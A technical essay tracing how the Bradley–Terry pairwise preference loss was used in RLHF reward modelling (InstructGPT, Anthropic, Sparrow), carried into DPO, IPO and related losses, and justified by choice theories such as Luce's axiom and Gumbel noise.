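Several OpenAI researchers, including Amodei and Brown, later moved to Anthropic, and the loss appears in the company's first large alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). The paper cites Christiano et al. for the loss and calls it the "preference modeling loss".

They also acknowledged the limits of the pairwise loss, writing that it was clearly "not the most natural loss function for some applications". Where an answer is either right or wrong, they thought it better to predict the correctness of each answer separately. For multiple-choice questions, they suggested maximising the probability of the right option among all the options. They used the pairwise loss anyway because they were mainly interested in preferences, and because a single format let them study how training on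 one kind of data carried over to another.

To keep one format, Askell and colleagues turned all their data into pairs. For a true-or-false question, they paired the question followed by the right label with the same question followed by the wrong one, and marked the first as preferred. They drew millions more pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, they treated the version of an article before vandalism as better than the version after it. Training on these pairs first helped the model learn more from the later, smaller sets of human comparisons. The loss needs only an ordering of two texts, so votes, edits and test results can all supply training pairs. This flexibility is a practical reason to use the loss that doesn't depend on a theory of how people choose.

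Their experiments compared preference modelling with imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the good examples. Preference modelling did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, and about equally well on tasks where answers are right or wrong, such as code judged by tests. They did not test a second preference loss. They noted that training on all the options at once might have worked better on one multiple-choice test, but did not pursue this.

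Askell and colleagues also used the same formula to rank whole models. Contractors made about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models, and the researchers fitted one score per model with the loss they had used for single texts. They reported the results as Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. That lead equals about 0.58 on the reward model's scale, so people who ran evaluations and people who trained reward models could now use the same unit.

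### Why InstructGPT trained on whole rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reused the loss from the summarisation project but changed how they collected the data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who read one prompt produced 6 comparisons from four answers or 36 from nine. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

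Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all these pairs together as if they were separate data points, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the network could be updated on the same text eight times per pass. A reward model of this kind starts to memorise its data if it sees each example even twice.

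Their solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element:

1. The network reads each of the K answers once and gives it a score.
2. The program subtracts the scores from one another to get the reward gap for every pair.
3. It applies −log σ to each gap, averages over the pairs and updates the network once.

Each answer now contributes to one update instead of K − 1. Accuracy and loss on held-out data improved a great deal. This method also saves computation, because processing an answer takes a lot of it and subtracting two numbers takes almost none. For nine answers, the researchers count 9 forward passes instead of 36. A batch of 64 prompts could hold 2,304 comparisons while requiring the network to process at most 576 answers.

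The gradient shows what the combined update does. Adding up the pushes that one answer gets from all its pairs gives, before the averaging,

push on answer i = (pairs it won) − (pairs the model expected it to win),

where the expected number is the sum of σ(r_i − r_j) over the other answers j. If four answers start with equal scores, the model expects each to win 1.5 of its three pairs. The actual numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the pushes are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with a player gaining points for winning more games than the ratings predicted.

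Reusing the network's work across pairs depends on each answer having its own score. A network that read two answers together and returned a probability for the pair would need a separate pass for each of the 36 pairs.

Training on rankings also violates the loss's assumption that each pair is an independent event. The three pairs among three answers have eight possible outcomes, and two of those are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the answers are equally good, independent comparisons would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but a ranked list can never contain one. So Ouyang and colleagues could not have learned from their data whether their contractors' preferences were ever cyclic, which is one way the Bradley–Terry model can be wrong.

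They also dropped ties, although the instructions encouraged contractors to mark them when two answers seemed equally good. Christiano and colleagues had counted a tie as half a win for each side. If 60 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 20 see no difference, dropping the ties gives a fitted gap of log(60/20), or 1.10, which exaggerates the preference for A. Splitting each tie in half gives log(70/30), or 0.85.

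The result was good enough for their purposes. In an experiment that divided the contractors into five groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data was used in training, and 69.6% of the choices made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The single score was useful in the reinforcement-learning stage too. The algorithm needs a second network, called the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect. Ouyang and colleagues started it from a copy of the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. The copy needed no changes because both networks take in text and return one number.

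### The name comes back

In 2022 the method spread to full chat assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful reply or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers trained preference models on these choices and used the scores as rewards. A preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on a mixture learned both.

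Bai and colleagues checked how well their scores matched real choice frequencies and what that implied for reinforcement learning. They also split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimisation gave higher scores than the independent one.

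Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, two other chat systems of 2022, learned from absolute ratings of single replies rather than comparisons, and neither used reinforcement learning. Teams that did use reinforcement learning on human judgments needed a reward for every output, and the OpenAI papers had shown how to get one from comparisons.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant trained at DeepMind. Raters picked the best of several replies, and separately judged whether a conversation had broken one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. The researchers trained a preference model on the choices. For the rules, they used a model that predicts whether a given rule has been broken, which is close to what Askell and colleagues had recommended for yes-or-no questions. They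 also used the scores without further training, by having the system write several replies, some with evidence from a web search and some without, and keep the one with the best scores.

In an appendix, Glaese and colleagues call their preference models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models" and cite the 1952 paper. They add that the models have the same form as those of Ziegler and colleagues, who had not mentioned Bradley and Terry or Luce. Geoffrey Irving was an author of both the Glaese and Ziegler papers.

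| Work | Human judgments | How the researchers placed the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | Followed the 2017 paper in asking for choices |
| Böhm and colleagues | Ratings, converted to pairs | Cross-entropy on preferences |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Learning to rank |
| Askell and colleagues | Pairs from many sources | Preference modelling, from the 2017 paper |
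| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of four to nine answers | The loss of the 2020 summarisation paper |
| Bai and colleagues | Better (or worse) of two replies | Preference modelling and Elo scores |
| Glaese and colleagues | Best of several replies | Bradley–Terry (Elo) model, from 1952 |

Christiano and colleagues named the Bradley–Terry model in 2017. Later language-model papers kept the formula but largely dropped the name, which returned once the method was established. The papers that made the method famous mostly cited the previous paper and didn't defend the model as a theory of how people decide, which suggests that researchers hadn't chosen the loss for that reason. The teams also overlapped. Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper and four of the papers in the table, and Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and three of them. Ziegler and colleagues released code for reward modelling, Stiennon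 and colleagues released their comparisons, and Askell and colleagues then used those comparisons as a test. Anyone who downloaded such comparisons had pairs of winners and losers, which is the format the loss takes as input.

 

The loss was convenient as well as familiar, mostly because each output has its own score. The network reads each output only once, reinforcement learning can use the score as its reward, and a team can pick the best of many drafts by sorting them. A probit model would offer the same benefits, but the logistic model has two further advantages. Its cross-entropy loss is already in every machine-learning library, and its formula extends easily from two options to four, whereas a four-option probit has to be approximated numerically. None of these papers gives either advantage as a reason, so these explanations are likely but undocumented.

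### Practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the loss had entered textbooks, and Lambert presents the Bradley–Terry reward model as the canonical one. The main challenge to it comes from language-model judges, which write out an assessment before giving a result, whereas the older reward model returns only a number.

Some language-model judges write an assessment of a single answer and end with a score. The Bradley–Terry loss can still be applied to the difference between two such scores, but training is harder. An ordinary reward model's score is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so its gradient can be computed directly. A judge's score depends on words it has sampled, and a gradient cannot pass through a sampled word. Developers have to use reinforcement learning instead, sampling several assessments and making the better ones more likely. Feng and colleagues developed Bradley–Terry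 Policy Optimization (2025) for this case, keeping the 1952 likelihood as the objective.

Other judges read two answers together and pick the better one. They don't score each answer separately, so there is no reward gap to use in a Bradley–Terry loss. They would also have required more computation in InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage, which ran for 256,000 episodes and needed a reward for a new answer in each. The reward model computed that reward by reading the answer once, whereas a pairwise judge would have needed a second answer for comparison and would have had to write a verdict on the pair.

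Developers therefore use such judges to evaluate finished models and to replace human raters in producing the comparisons used to train an ordinary reward model. Developers still train that reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

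## What does direct preference optimization need from it?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage but keeps the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wanted to simplify RLHF and found a way to train the language model directly on the comparisons. Their derivation uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but whether that is a new reason to prefer the formula depends on which parts of it the derivation uses.

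### The derivation

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over answers y written by π. For any reward r, the exact solution is the policy that Ziegler and colleagues had given in 2019, here with its normalising constant Z(x):

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

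r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Nobody can use this solution directly, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by working backwards from the policy to the reward. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels from the reward gap:

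r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [ π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log [ π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ].

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step puts this gap into the logistic function, replaces π* with the model in training, π, and takes the negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

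Direct preference optimization uses the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Each comparison requires four probabilities, those of the two answers under the current model and under a frozen reference policy. Training involves no sampling from the model.

The gradient of direct preference optimization keeps the Bradley–Terry weighting, which puts more weight on the comparisons the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

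### Does the substitution lose anything?

A reward model can assign any scores, whereas β log(π/π_ref) must come from a policy whose probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this restriction doesn't limit which Bradley–Terry preferences can be represented, as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Those preferences depend only on the gaps between a prompt's scores, and among all the scorings with the same gaps, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). It is the scoring for which Z(x) equals 1.

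Suppose β = 1 and two answers, equally likely under the reference policy, have scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Then Z is 0.5 × 4.48 + 0.5 × 1.65, or about 3.07. Subtracting its logarithm, 1.12, from the scores gives 0.38 and −0.62. The best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and log(0.731/0.5) and log(0.269/0.5) are also 0.38 and −0.62. DPO therefore fixes the zero point of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined.

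The method also worked in practice. On a task of writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward at any given KL divergence than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit summarization, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. Every DPO run used the logistic curve, so the experiments support the substitution but don't show how a different curve would have performed.

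### What each step uses

The formula for the best policy holds for any reward, whether it comes from human comparisons, a mathematics checker or random assignment. Its exponential comes from the KL penalty and is unrelated to the similar-looking exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula.

For Z(x) to cancel, the probability of a preference must depend only on the reward gap. If people instead chose according to the ratio of two rewards, adding the same unknown constant to both rewards would change the ratio, so Z(x) would remain and the method would fail. With a choice model that gives no score to each answer, the method would fail at an earlier step, because there would be no reward to replace.

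The logistic function enters only at the end, and any other link function could take its place. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, write the preference model with a general rising curve g and treat the logistic as one case. With the normal curve Φ, the same steps give a probit version of DPO:

loss = −log Φ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

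DPO therefore needs the score-difference structure of Bradley–Terry but not its logistic curve. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the Bradley–Terry model "depends only on the difference of rewards". They called the model a popular choice and did not argue that the logistic was the right curve. They also extended DPO to full rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's choice rule repeatedly, first to pick the best answer, then the best of the rest. The constant cancels there too, because it multiplies the strength of every answer.

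DPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model to be true. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the two-stage method have the same best policy even when people's choices don't follow the model, provided that the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. If the model is wrong, both methods have the same error.

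The logistic curve does make one formula neater. If a share P of raters prefers answer 1 to answer 2, then

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · [ P / (1 − P) ]^(1/β).

Under Bradley–Terry, the policy's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a power of the raters' odds. With a probit, the second factor can't be written this simply, but training never has to compute that factor.

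### Two answers and two curves

Suppose the reference policy generates two answers equally often, and 75% of raters prefer the first. The logistic model puts the reward gap at ln 3, or 1.10. With β = 1, the best policy generates the first answer 75% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.5, the gap has twice the effect on the log-odds, and the share rises to 90%.

For the probit model, with noise of standard deviation 1 on the gap, the fitted gap is the point where Φ reaches 0.75, which is 0.674. The best policy then writes the first answer 66% of the time at β = 1 and 79% at β = 0.5. Both models predict the raters' choices equally well, but they lead to different policies because they measure reward in different units, and the effect of β depends on those units.

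A probit user could match the logistic policy for this pair by setting β to about 0.61. The same β would not give an exact match for pairs with other win rates, because the two curves differ in shape as well as scale.

### When every rater agrees

The October 2023 paper by Azar and colleagues also contains the best-known objection to DPO. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the fitted reward gap grows without limit, because no finite gap gives a predicted probability of 1. The best policy then never writes B, whatever the weight β on the KL penalty, because an infinite reward gap outweighs any finite penalty.

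Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though real preferences seldom are. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a sample of one rater is always unanimous. In many datasets, the observed preference for a pair is therefore 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues also pointed out that, with many possible answers and little data, some answers will appear only a few times and never win. DPO pushes the probability of those answers towards zero, even though there is very little evidence against them.

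The same argument applies in theory to the two-stage method, since both methods have the same optimum. Azar and colleagues suggested that the two-stage method does better in practice because its reward model never reaches its optimum. Developers regularise the reward model and stop its training early, so its scores stay moderate and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no reward model and so lacks that protection, although its users can also stop training early.

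To locate the problem, Azar and colleagues wrote a general objective in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(P) minus the KL penalty. Here P is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing the log odds for Ψ gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Log odds rise steeply as P approaches 1, so raising P from 0.99 to 0.9933 increases them as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

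### A squared loss as the remedy

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(P) = P, so an answer's reward becomes its average probability of beating an answer from the dataset. Because this reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty always has some effect. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward.

The best policy again has an exact form. For every pair of answers, the gap between their log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), must equal the difference between their average win rates divided by β. Nobody observes those averages, only the winner of each comparison. Azar and colleagues proved that putting the observed result, 1 or 0, in place of the difference leaves the best policy unchanged, provided both answers come independently from the same source. Counting each comparison once in each order then gives

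loss = ( log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] − 1/(2β) )².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred answer and the other widens, whereas IPO sets a target gap and penalises overshooting it. With β = 1, IPO's target is for the preferred answer to become e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely relative to the other as it was under the reference policy.

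For each method, the table shows how often the best policy writes the one of two answers that raters prefer, when the reference policy writes both answers equally often and β = 1.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Logistic (DPO) | Probit version of DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Changing the link function would not answer the objection, because the probit, like the logistic, puts no upper limit on the gap. Under IPO, β still affects the policy even when the raters are unanimous. The policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, close to the reference policy's 0.5, and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

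Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems. In one, each pair of three answers was compared once, with A preferred to B and C, and B preferred to C. DPO learned to always produce A at every value of β they tried, but IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

Another test compared four answers with some cyclic preferences among them. One answer beat every rival 75% of the time. Another beat one rival 99% of the time but the other two only 25% of the time. They report that IPO chose the first answer and DPO the second. The logistic loss can't fully account for this result. When all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, which also puts the first answer on top, so DPO's choice probably reflects how they sampled the pairs or how long they trained. They left tests on language models to future work.

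*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected answer. With β = 0.5, the target gap is 1. If the reference policy is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to generate the rejected answer as the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss is still e (about 2.7) times as likely to generate the rejected one.

The reward also depends on which answers are in the dataset, which is why *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the sampling distribution and the reference policy as separate inputs. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled answers, B has a higher average win rate than A, although most people prefer A to B. Under DPO, the mix of answers in the data would not have this effect if the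 Bradley–Terry model held, but these preferences violate it.

### Other losses, same recipe

DPO and IPO belong to a larger family that also includes SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), another method from 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of SLiC that trains a policy with the hinge loss Akrour and colleagues had used for robots, with β times the log-ratio gap in place of the reward gap.

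In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated the choice between two answers as binary classification. They took one of the many losses statisticians use for that problem, wrote it as a function of the reward gap, and replaced the gap with d, which is β times the log-ratio gap. The loss must slope downwards at d = 0 so that training initially raises the preferred answer relative to the other.

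| Loss | Formula | Preference method | What training does when d is already large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^−d) | DPO | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | SLiC | Stops |
| Squared | (d − 1)² | IPO | Narrows the gap again |
| Exponential | e^−d | New in 2024 | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − d)² | New in 2024 | Stops |
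| Savage | 1/(1 + e^d)² | New in 2024 | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |

Tang and colleagues proved that, for any loss built on the difference between two answers' scores, the best policy is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the same loss. DPO's equivalence with RLHF therefore doesn't depend on the logistic function. They made no assumption about how people choose, and argued that the score difference comes from RLHF's aim of maximising a reward, which already requires one number per answer. If so, researchers would need the score difference even without the Bradley–Terry model.

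The shape of each loss affects how tightly it holds the policy to the reference. Near the reference policy, a smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by the ratio of its curvature to its slope at zero. That ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for the logistic, so DPO needs about twice the β to hold the model equally close at the start. For a probit the ratio would be about 0.8. (The squared loss in the table aims for a log-ratio gap of 1/β, so its β is twice the one in IPO's original formula.)

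Tang and colleagues then compared the losses on summarisation, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released and an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained with each loss at many values of β and tested the policy every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The best win rates were similar and came at similar KL divergences. Choosing a good β mattered more than choosing the loss, and the best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the others. In a second test, a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well.

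These results weaken the case both for the logistic curve and for replacing it. The failure Azar and colleagues described does occur in toy problems, but a well-tuned DPO did about as well as IPO in these experiments. Tang and colleagues suggested that this is because preferences between real answers are almost never deterministic. They tested only one task and used a model as the judge, so their evidence that the losses perform similarly is stronger than their evidence that any of them performs well.

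They also found that training can depart from the theory. In RLHF the KL penalty applies to answers the current policy writes, whereas DPO and its relatives use only answers from a fixed dataset. The two penalties agree at the exact optimum but can diverge during training. With the squared loss, in the region where the two moved together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30, while the penalty on the dataset's answers ranged from about 0.03 to 3. The logistic loss produced slightly larger swings in KL divergence than most of the other losses.

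### What a gap leaves free

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, which lets Z(x) cancel but has a drawback. If training makes both answers in a pair ten times less likely, the gap and the loss stay the same. The lost probability goes to other answers, which raters may never have seen. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this point about both DPO and IPO, which keep the ratio between two answers near its reference value but not the probability of each answer.

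Xiao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model learned to separate preferred from rejected answers, but the preferred answers became less likely than they were before training. To fix this, they add two squared terms to the loss, which pull the log-ratio of the preferred answer towards 1/(2β) and that of the rejected answer towards −1/(2β). They report consistent gains over DPO, including on reasoning tasks. A probit version of DPO would need the same fix, because the problem comes from using the difference between the two log-ratios, not from the logistic curve.

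### Two meanings of β

Developers usually read DPO's β as the strength of the KL penalty, as in RLHF. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it also contains the noise in people's choices. Let s be the scale of that noise, so that people prefer y_w with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/s), and let λ be the strength of the KL penalty. The derivation gives r_w − r_l = λΔ, where Δ is the log-ratio gap. Substituting this gives

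P(y_w preferred) = σ( (λ/s) · Δ ),

so DPO's β is λ/s. The usual formula hides the noise by setting s to 1. The comparisons can't reveal the two numbers separately, because a penalty of 0.1 with noise of 1 gives exactly the same loss as a penalty of 0.2 with noise of 2. A developer who doubles β may be doubling the penalty or assuming that raters are half as noisy. In the earlier example, a 75% preference implies a reward gap of s · ln 3, so the less noise there is, the smaller the gap behind the same votes and the less reason the policy has to move.

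β also sets the pace of training. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size β · σ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start, when the policy still matches the reference. According to the formula for the best policy, a smaller β should let the model move further. With a plain gradient-descent optimiser, it also shrinks every update. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at four values of β with the same learning rate. The final KL divergence was largest at an intermediate value, 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, against 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest values the model barely left the reference policy. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates and mostly hide this effect in the usual range of β, from 0.01 to 0.2.

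The loss is also a poor way to compare runs with different β, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback had nearly identical validation losses, but one had about three times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged and stops β from scaling the updates. This doesn't separate the noise from the penalty, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it beats a carefully tuned DPO. Switching to a probit wouldn't separate them either, because the normal distribution has its own noise scale. Nor would it stop β from scaling the updates, since Kruzhilov shows that β multiplies the gradient for any loss of the form −log F(βΔ), where F is the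 cumulative distribution function of the noise.

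## Do people choose the way the model assumes?

Reward modelling and DPO both work without the Bradley–Terry model being true, but if it is true, the gap between two fitted scores is the log odds that a person prefers one output to the other. The model would be true if people were Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. People who choose this way usually pick the better option and rarely pick a much worse one.

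The best case for the theory is that three quite different arguments lead to it.

### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a choice rule from a condition on behaviour, now called Luce's choice axiom. The axiom implies that the ratio between how often people choose any two options stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If diners choose soup twice as often as salad when the menu has nothing else, they must still do so after the restaurant adds a curry.

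To get from the axiom to a formula, pick one option as a standard and let v(x) be the chance of choosing x divided by the chance of choosing the standard. By the axiom, v(x) is a fixed number that does not depend on the menu. On any menu the choice probabilities are proportional to v, and they must add up to 1, so

P(x) = v(x) / (sum of v over all the options).

For two options, this is Bradley and Terry's ratio of strengths. Writing v as e^r gives the Luce–Shepard rule that Christiano and colleagues cited. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) presents this substitution as a further assumption. Any positive v can be written as e^r, so the assumption is that r is also the reward a person wants an AI system to pursue.

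### Gumbel noise

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed reward r, but a person perceives it on a given occasion as r + ε, where ε is random noise, and picks the option with the higher perceived reward. Chu and Ghahramani's probit model used normal noise. Suppose instead that each ε is drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, where ε is below t with probability exp(−e^−t).

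Let d be the reward gap r₁ − r₂. The person prefers option 1 whenever ε₂ is less than ε₁ + d. Averaging over all the values t that ε₁ can take gives

P(1 preferred) = ∫ e^−t · exp(−e^−t) · exp(−e^−(t+d)) dt.

The first two factors are the density of ε₁ at t, and the third is the probability that ε₂ falls below t + d. Substituting z = e^−t simplifies the integral to

∫₀^∞ exp( −z(1 + e^−d) ) dz = 1 / (1 + e^−d) = σ(d).

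The difference between two independent Gumbel variables therefore follows the logistic distribution. The same calculation with more options gives Luce's rule.

The noise ε can represent differences in taste rather than error. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that suggests dinner recipes, where r is a recipe's general appeal and ε is one person's taste. A 73% preference can then mean that 73% of people like the first recipe better.

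The derivation's weak point is its choice of distribution. The Gumbel distribution usually describes maxima, such as a river's highest level in a year, and the derivation gives no reason why a rater's impressions should follow it. Pairwise data could not confirm the choice either, because other noise distributions also produce logistic differences.

### Maximum entropy

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reached the formula by assuming as little as possible about the person. They drew on Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that fact. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, since any other would build in information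 the observer lacks. Maximising −Σ P log P while holding the average reward fixed makes log P a straight-line function of reward, so

P(x) ∝ e^(k·r(x)).

The rationality coefficient k is the inverse of the noise scale s in Kruzhilov's analysis of DPO. A person who always picks the best option has an infinite k, and one who picks at random has a k of 0.

The maximum-entropy argument matters less for pairs than for longer lists, because with two options the average reward already fixes the probabilities. If the better option is worth 1 more than the other and the person's average reward is 0.1 below the better option's, they must be picking the worse option 10% of the time. The derivation also gives each set of options its own k. For the same shortfall of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 implies a k of 2.2 and a gap of 2 implies a k of 1.5. Bradley–Terry uses one k for every pair, which follows from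 the derivation only if the observer knows the person's average reward over all the comparisons together, and not for each pair.

### One rule for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues wanted to show that the same rule could be used to interpret almost anything a person does around a robot. In their method, the designer specifies the options the person was choosing between and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The person is then assumed to choose according to the Boltzmann formula.

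| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | The two runs | The run itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every run they could have shown | The run itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | The run cut short, or the run completed |
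| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction they could have given | The runs that fit the instruction |

Suppose a robot's planned run is worth −2 to its owner and stopping now is worth 0. With k = 1, the owner reaches for the off switch with probability σ(2), or 88%. The robot can learn from this choice with the same loss it would use for a comparison between the two runs.

The recipe puts many sources of evidence into the same units, which makes them easier to combine. Jeon and colleagues tried this with demonstrations and comparisons on simulated grids, averaging over 50 sets of true preferences. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly, comparisons refined it later, and using both worked better than using comparisons alone. But the simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment did not test the formula's account of human error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning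 from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general model as useful and widely used, but notes that it has critics.

### The product rule

The Bradley–Terry model's rule that odds multiply along a chain needs only three items to check. Write odds(A, B) for the chance that people prefer A to B divided by the chance that they prefer B to A. Because reward gaps are log odds and add up,

odds(A, C) = odds(A, B) × odds(B, C).

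A researcher could test this by collecting many independent judgments of each of the three pairs. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds are 2.33 to 1 each time. Under the model, these odds multiply to 5.44 to 1, so about 84% should prefer A to C.

The test takes a lot of data. With 100 judgments per pair, sampling error would make any result from roughly 72% to 93% compatible with the prediction. Preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough to estimate the odds.

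### A small improvement and an unrelated rival

The product rule is most likely to fail when some options resemble each other much more than others do. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem. Answer A rhymes, answer B is in free verse, and raters split evenly between them. Answer A′ is A with one clumsy line repaired. 95% of raters choose A′ over A, because the two poems are otherwise identical. But raters still split evenly between A′ and B, because one repaired line matters little next to the choice between rhyme and free verse.

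| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Reward gap the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A′ and A | 95% | 2.94 |
| A′ and B | 50% | 0 |
| A and B | 50% | 0 |

To fit the last two rows, A′ and A must both have the same score as B, and therefore the same score as each other. To fit the first row, their scores must be 2.94 apart, so no set of scores fits all three rows. If the three pairs are equally common in the training data, the best-fitting scores wrongly predict all three preferences: 79% of raters preferring A′ to A, 66% preferring A′ to B and 34% preferring A to B.

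Replacing the logistic curve would not remove the contradiction. Under a probit model, the gap would be 1.64 instead of 2.94 for the first row, but it would still be 0 for the other two.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of similar options in 1960, soon after Luce's book appeared. The psychologist Amos Tversky later proposed that people ignore the features two options share and choose based on those that differ. Pairs like A′ and A occur in preference training. For example, Askell and colleagues paired versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after vandalism.

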